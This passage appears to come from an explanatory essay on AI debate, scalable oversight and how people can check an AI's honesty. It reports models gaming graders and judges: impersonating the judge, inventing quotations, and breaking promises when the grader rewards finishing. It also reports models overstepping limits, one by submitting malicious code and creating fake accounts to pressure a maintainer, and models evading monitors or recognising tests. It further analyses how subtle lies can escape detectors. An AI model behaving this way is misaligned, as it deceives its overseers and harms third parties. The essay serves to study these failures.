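Debate may also be the wrong format for some judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which the two advisers worked through their disagreement together. The cooperative procedure did 6.3% better than debate with the weakest judge but about 3% worse with two stronger ones. These figures come from a single pair of advisers. Cooperation also removes the conflict of interest that gives each adviser a reason to expose the other, so it would be risky with advisers that might collude.

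### Training the rivals

In the experiments so far, the debaters didn't learn from the judge's decisions. Training on those decisions could make them more honest, as Irving and colleagues hoped, or better at fooling the judge.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether its answers were correct, and the model earned a reward when the judge accepted them. The reward did not depend on the true answers. In one version the model only solved problems, and in the other it also acted as a critic, earning a reward when the judge rejected the solution.

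Without a critic, the model learned to manipulate the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included comments that impersonated the judge or critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%, while training on the true answers reached 77.3%. Avoiding the later decline matters more, because a developer without the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

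But the critic didn't become honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to look for something to criticize in almost every one because it received more reward when the judge rejected a solution. In early experiments without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won nearly every time, since the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words. They think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

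When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, although the solver also used capital letters and accusations. Kenton and colleagues also report that in a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and others, solutions improved but critics learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. A debate can produce better answers even when the debaters don't argue honestly.

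These were mathematics problems, where flaws are usually definite enough for a critic to point out. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones when there is no clear right answer.

### When the debaters outgrow the judge

The critic has to know more than the judge to be useful, but a judge that is too far behind may not understand the objection. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as this gap grows. They compared models using *Elo* ratings, a system from chess. If one player is rated *D* points above another, its chance of winning is

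1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

Engels and colleagues took each model's general ability from a public ranking based on users' preferences, where a 400-point advantage corresponds to winning about 91% of the time. They had the models play four games in which one side tried to deceive or escape an overseer. From the results, they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model were 400 points stronger. The estimates assume the best possible chain of overseers, in which each model checks a somewhat stronger one.

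| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a program with a hidden malicious function | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

The estimate means that a judge would learn almost nothing from a debate across a gap this large, since a judge that tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. Debate seems to be the safest game, but its success rate isn't directly comparable with those of the others, in which an overseer that acted at random would almost never win.

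The trend in debate was more encouraging than this estimate. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges chose the right side more often, and more capable debaters weren't harder to judge. On another set, greater ability made little difference for judges or debaters. The models were much weaker than today's, and the researchers told them to deceive instead of training them to, so the figures are a poor guide to how current systems would perform. Engels and colleagues also assumed that the debaters would oppose each other, and warn that advanced agents might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

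### Does persuasive skill favour the truth?

People are the judges in many debates, and AI is better at persuading them than the best human persuaders tested. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, raised people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, where people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

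The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from quantity. It wrote an average of 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and answered almost immediately. When the researchers made it write short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37.

Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners' suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). These results suggest that listeners gave persuaders little reason to be accurate. They don't prove that a false claim persuades as well as a true one, because Hackenburg and colleagues didn't vary accuracy experimentally. Among people the researchers contacted again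 five to ten months later, the persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed previously right assistants 67% of the time and previously wrong ones 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so a record of being wrong did not make participants less likely to follow an assistant.

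Arguing for the truth gave assistants an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their own answers. This may be partly because Jones and colleagues chose questions that people often get wrong, so the true answer may have seemed less plausible from the start.

In both of these studies, nobody argued for the other side. Khan and colleagues' experiment suggests that an opponent can change which side benefits from persuasive skill. Making debaters more persuasive increased their advantage when arguing for the correct answer and made judges more accurate, whereas making a lone adviser more persuasive made judges less accurate. Debaters could also support their claims with verified quotations, and a limit of 150 words per turn kept false arguments from winning through sheer length.

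Khan and colleagues measured judges' accuracy in debates between copies of the same model, but competitors in a market may be less evenly matched. Suppose arguing for the truth adds 100 Elo points, but the dishonest side uses a model 200 points more persuasive. By the Elo formula, the dishonest side would win about 64% of debates. A marketplace that wants sellers to expose each other's lies might therefore have to give them equally capable advocates.

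## Can people check an AI's honesty without taking its word?

Whether an AI system is honest depends on what it would do in many situations, including ones that nobody watches, so people can't settle the question by checking one fact, as a judge sometimes can with the last disputed point in a debate. People have four main kinds of evidence: the system's statements about itself, its behaviour in tests, the reasoning it writes before it acts, and measurements of activity inside its neural network. Statements are purely conventional signals, since a dishonest system can make them as easily as an honest one. The other three are harder to fake, but none is quite an assessment signal.

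### How easily could a system fake each kind?

| Evidence | How a dishonest system could look honest | What makes this difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | Say that it is honest | Nothing |
| Behaviour in tests | Behave well whenever it recognizes a test | Tests that look like ordinary work |
| Written reasoning | Leave out the dishonest part | Tasks too hard to do without writing |
| Internal measurements | Have internal activity that researchers misread | Training that never rewarded a particular reading |

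A case from July 2026 shows how little people can learn about a model's conduct from its answers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. The model took actions outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026).

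*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Mythos 5's answers were a poor guide to what it would do, though they may not have been lies, since a model can answer a question correctly and then fail to apply the answer during a task.

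Tests are better evidence, but they work differently for ability and for honesty. A system can't fake solving a problem that is beyond its ability, though it may hide that it can solve one. A dishonest system can pass an honesty test by telling the truth until the test ends, while an honest system has little reason to lie, so failing the test is stronger evidence than passing it.

People can look for deception in a language model's *chain of thought*, the intermediate steps it writes out to solve hard problems. If the model can't plan a deception without writing the plan down, a reader can find it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, used this method when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

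However, models are becoming less dependent on writing out their reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to a Chinese news report on this work, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The report puts the limit for the models AISI had tested before at about 6 minutes.

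Recent models are also better than earlier ones at leaving certain content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Because the researchers told the models to do this, the tests don't show how often models do it in ordinary use. AISI also found that recent models evade monitors that have access only to their actions more often than earlier models did.

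Developers can weaken this evidence by grading the reasoning as well as the answer. Training then favours reasoning that graders like, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic disclosed exposing written reasoning to this pressure.

Internal measurements are probably the hardest evidence to fake. Training usually rewards a model for its outputs, so a dishonest model has usually not been trained to make its internal activity look honest. But researchers have to learn what the activity means from cases where they already know whether the model is being honest, and a measurement that identifies familiar lies may miss an unfamiliar kind. If developers then trained a model until its measurements looked honest, they might change the measurements without changing the behaviour, which would make them a conventional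 signal that a dishonest model could also produce.

### When the system can tell it is a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a test of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. That could make its good behaviour in the test almost useless as evidence.

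Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a model is a pretender, which behaves well in every test it recognizes and misbehaves in 80% of the others. An honest model always behaves well. If a pretender could never recognize a test, one good result would lower the chance from 10% to about 2%. If it could recognize half of all tests, the chance would fall only to about 6%, and if it could recognize 96%, only to 9.7%.

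AISI's 96%, though, measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, not how often it concluded that it was. The figure also needs to be compared with how often the model has the same thought during real work, because suspicion helps a pretender only if it can tell tests from real work. A pretender that suspected a test in 96% of tests and 90% of real tasks, and behaved well whenever it was suspicious, would behave well in at least 90% of its real tasks.

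An honest model can also notice that a situation looks artificial. Anthropic's guidance for Claude allows it to point out a suspected test but asks it to behave as if the consequences may be real. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) uses the term *evaluation invariance* for a model behaving the same way whether or not it suspects a test, and argues that this matters more than whether it suspects one.

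An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of Anthropic's behavioural tests, and a judge scored how far the model's awareness of being tested had influenced its choices. The readings linked that awareness to a specific choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But the choice could have been to take more care or less. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

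A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better, but it may also behave worse if it thinks nothing is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. The test instructions said the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In AISI's recreated exercise, Mythos 5 often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. So when a model writes that it suspects a test, the suspicion may be an excuse for its action rather than the cause. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

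Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. The same problem had come up in early 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's report on that model, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the testing company Apollo Research found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo expected to learn little about its alignment without substantial further experiments. In its review of the risks from Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also warned that test awareness might have weakened Anthropic's assessment.

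A direct way to check a model's honesty is to change what it believes about its situation, keep everything else the same, and see whether its behaviour changes. AISI found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are monitored. Researchers at Apollo and OpenAI have used a more elaborate version of this test to study what models believe about their graders.

### Signals aimed at the grader

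In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated one, scores a model's outputs. The grader is a receiver too, and its scores influence what the model does later. A model that does what its developers want and one that does whatever the grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) presents a way to tell them apart.

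Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained the other on documents with those preferences reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

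| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it had learned about the grader. It often acknowledged the conflict in its reasoning but still sided with the grader.

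Training seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in particular, rather than simply better at absorbing documents. Højmark and colleagues tested this with preferences about coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Over the training run, models increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. When the documents set two other parties against each other, the effect changed comparatively little.

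The researchers put the beliefs into documents because a model may treat a preference stated in its instructions as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 saw a conflict between a grader and a user, assumed it was a test, and wrote the code the user wanted. A model that tries to please graders can therefore pass a test meant to detect this by guessing that graders will reward loyalty to users.

The models' written reasoning didn't fully reveal the tendency either. In tests designed to bring it out, the two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took an action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model took such an action without mentioning the grader in its reasoning.

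These were intermediate versions of an older model without safety training, so the percentages don't describe any system that people use. Models trained this way also don't always deceive. The later version kept its promise 91% of the time when it had learned that the grader valued honesty. An agent like this is honest where it expects the grader to reward honesty, and unpredictable elsewhere. A selling agent might describe products accurately in every test its developer runs, then exaggerate to customers if it believes that only sales count.

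### Does punishing lies teach honesty or concealment?

If a grader penalizes the lies it detects, a model can avoid the penalty by being honest or by lying in ways the grader misses. *AI Deception*, a survey by Chen and colleagues, predicts the second outcome, describing countermeasures as selection pressures that lead models to "evolve more covert and adaptive deceptive mechanisms". This claim appears in a diagram that cites no experiment, and it could mean two different things.

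Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 90 are crude lies and 10 are subtle ones. A detector catches 90% of the crude lies and 10% of the subtle ones, and developers keep only the answers that pass. That leaves 9 lies of each kind among 918 answers. Subtle lies now make up half of all lies, up from a tenth, so the detector would catch only half of the lies in this mix, down from 82%. But lies have fallen from 10% of answers to about 2%, and subtle lies are no more common than before. Host birds have the same effect on cuckoo eggs when they throw out the worst forgeries. In this weak sense, the survey's claim is almost certainly true, and it is compatible with progress. Mills (2026) suggests in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that something similar may be happening, with models becoming both safer and harder to monitor.

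The stronger claim, that penalties make subtle lies more common, depends on the payoffs. In the checking game, a lie gained 10 if believed and lost 40 if exposed. If the detector catches half of crude lies and a tenth of subtle ones, a crude lie loses 15 on average but a subtle one gains 5. Training with this penalty would teach a model to switch from crude lies to subtle ones, but only if it already tells subtle lies sometimes, because training can't reinforce behaviour that never occurs. Raising the penalty to 100 makes a subtle lie lose 1 on average, so honesty seems to be the better policy.

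False alarms can undo this. If the detector also flags 5% of honest answers, honesty costs 5 on average with a penalty of 100, which is worse than the subtle lie. In general, the subtle lie remains the better choice as long as

(*d* − *f*)*F* < (1 − *d*)*g*,

where *d* is the share of subtle lies that the detector catches, *f* is the share of honest answers it wrongly flags, *F* is the penalty and *g* is the gain from a lie that gets through. Here the penalty would have to exceed 180 to make honesty worthwhile. If the detector flags subtle lies no more often than honest answers, no penalty is large enough. Developers who want honesty therefore need a detector that works on the best lies the model can tell, which may be very different from the average lie.

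Studies offer evidence for both outcomes. Yang and colleagues' sellers fabricated less under penalties once a note explained the penalties, and the later version of o3 mostly kept its promise when it expected a reward for honesty. But automatic checks led Mahmud and colleagues' sender to leave things out instead of making things up. Højmark and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Bronson Schoen and others, in which training against misbehaviour carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. This suggests that some of the training taught the model about graders instead of changing its general behaviour.

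The survey goes further, claiming that nobody can remove deception from a capable model without damaging its intelligence. This confuses the ability to deceive with the tendency to do so. Any model that understands what readers will believe can mislead them, but Li and colleagues found no clear link between models' capability and their rate of misaligned emails.

Developers can reduce the risk of concealment by keeping some detectors out of training. A model that was never trained against a detector has had no chance to learn what that detector misses. This precaution gradually loses its value if developers keep revising the training until the reserved detector finds no problems, because they are then selecting models that pass it.

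### What outside checkers could establish

Most people can't run any of these checks and have to rely on a developer's account or on outside reviewers. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe and widespread misalignment that it didn't know about. It based this partly on its own alignment tests, and listed as a limitation that models might recognize tests more often than it believed.

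In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because alignment training or safeguards had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

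Relying on the limits of what models can do makes sense, because ability is easier to test than honesty. But this still requires that models don't hide their abilities, and it will stop being reassuring as they improve.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether its conclusions followed from its evidence, but they couldn't examine the underlying transcripts or run new tests. Even so, they saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

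Access to a company's systems and internal data can answer questions that written reports cannot. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring software and found that it would be much more effective if it also covered an agent's notes and reasoning. For a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR received a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

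The public saw much less of that evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so METR still had to use its judgment after seeing it. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's word instead of Anthropic's.

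In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside audits can't achieve much yet because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI would try to undermine human control. For example, it is hard to tell whether training has only taught a model to do well on alignment tests. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a pilot study of four AI companies, calls for clearer standards on what developers disclose to assessors and the public. One such standard could let assessors pick transcripts at random, so that a developer couldn't show them only the reassuring ones.
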